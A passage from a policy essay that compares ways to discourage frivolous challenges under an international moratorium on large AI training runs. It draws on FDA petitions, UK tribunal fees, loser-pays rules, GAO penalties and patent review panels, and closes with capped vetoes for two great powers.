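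These petitions seldom delay a drug, because a 2007 law forbids the FDA to hold up an approval over one unless public health requires it. The agency's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* records one application delayed by 28 days in the 2016 fiscal year and none in 2017, when the agency received 25 petitions. In 2023 it received four and approved 782 generic drugs, according to the FDA. The agency must still answer each petition within 150 days, which takes staff from other work. A similar rule against delays would do more harm to a state with a sincere complaint about a training run than it does to a drug company, because a regulator can recall a medicine but not a copied model.

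Fees deter poorer challengers more than richer ones. From 2013 until the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, Britain charged workers up to £1,200 to bring an employment claim, partly to discourage weak cases. Claims fell by about two thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, which suggests that the fees discouraged good claims at least as much as bad ones. A fee high enough to deter the United States or China would prevent most other governments from bringing challenges.

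Making the loser pay the winner's legal fees may discourage weak challenges. Florida did this for medical negligence claims from 1980 to 1985, and the economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder found that patients dropped more of their claims but won more of those they pursued. Under such a rule, a government that relied on secret intelligence might lose, and have to pay, in a case it could have won by revealing its source.

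Penalties for frivolous challenges work best against minor offenders. In 2016 GAO barred a small contractor from filing bid protests for a year after it had filed 150 in a single fiscal year. Punishing the drug company ViroPharma was harder. The FTC alleged that it had made 46 filings with the FDA and the courts between 2006 and 2012 to keep generic copies of an antibiotic off the market. The FTC sued in 2017, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the conduct had ended years before. A fine for a frivolous challenge would be even harder to collect from a great power. Penalties might also deter a small state from reporting a real danger if it feared that an unfriendly council would call its complaint frivolous.

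An independent panel that screens complaints is probably the best of these remedies, because it can reject weak complaints without charging states that bring good ones. The American patent office has used panels of specialist judges in this way since 2012. The judges normally have about six months to decide whether a challenge to a patent is reasonably likely to succeed on at least one point, and they can hear it only if it is. For years they let roughly two thirds of challenges through. But in 2025 the office's political leadership took over the decision, and it has refused a much larger share since. The members of a moratorium's panel would need fixed terms that no government could cut short, and they would have to decide within days.

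None of these remedies would restrain a veto under the two-power agreement, because a power can veto a run without filing a complaint that could be screened. The closest equivalent would be to give each power a fixed number of vetoes a year, so that it had to save them for the runs it feared most. The two powers would probably accept such a cap, like a third body to settle disagreements, only for runs slightly above the limit, such as the Canadian one.
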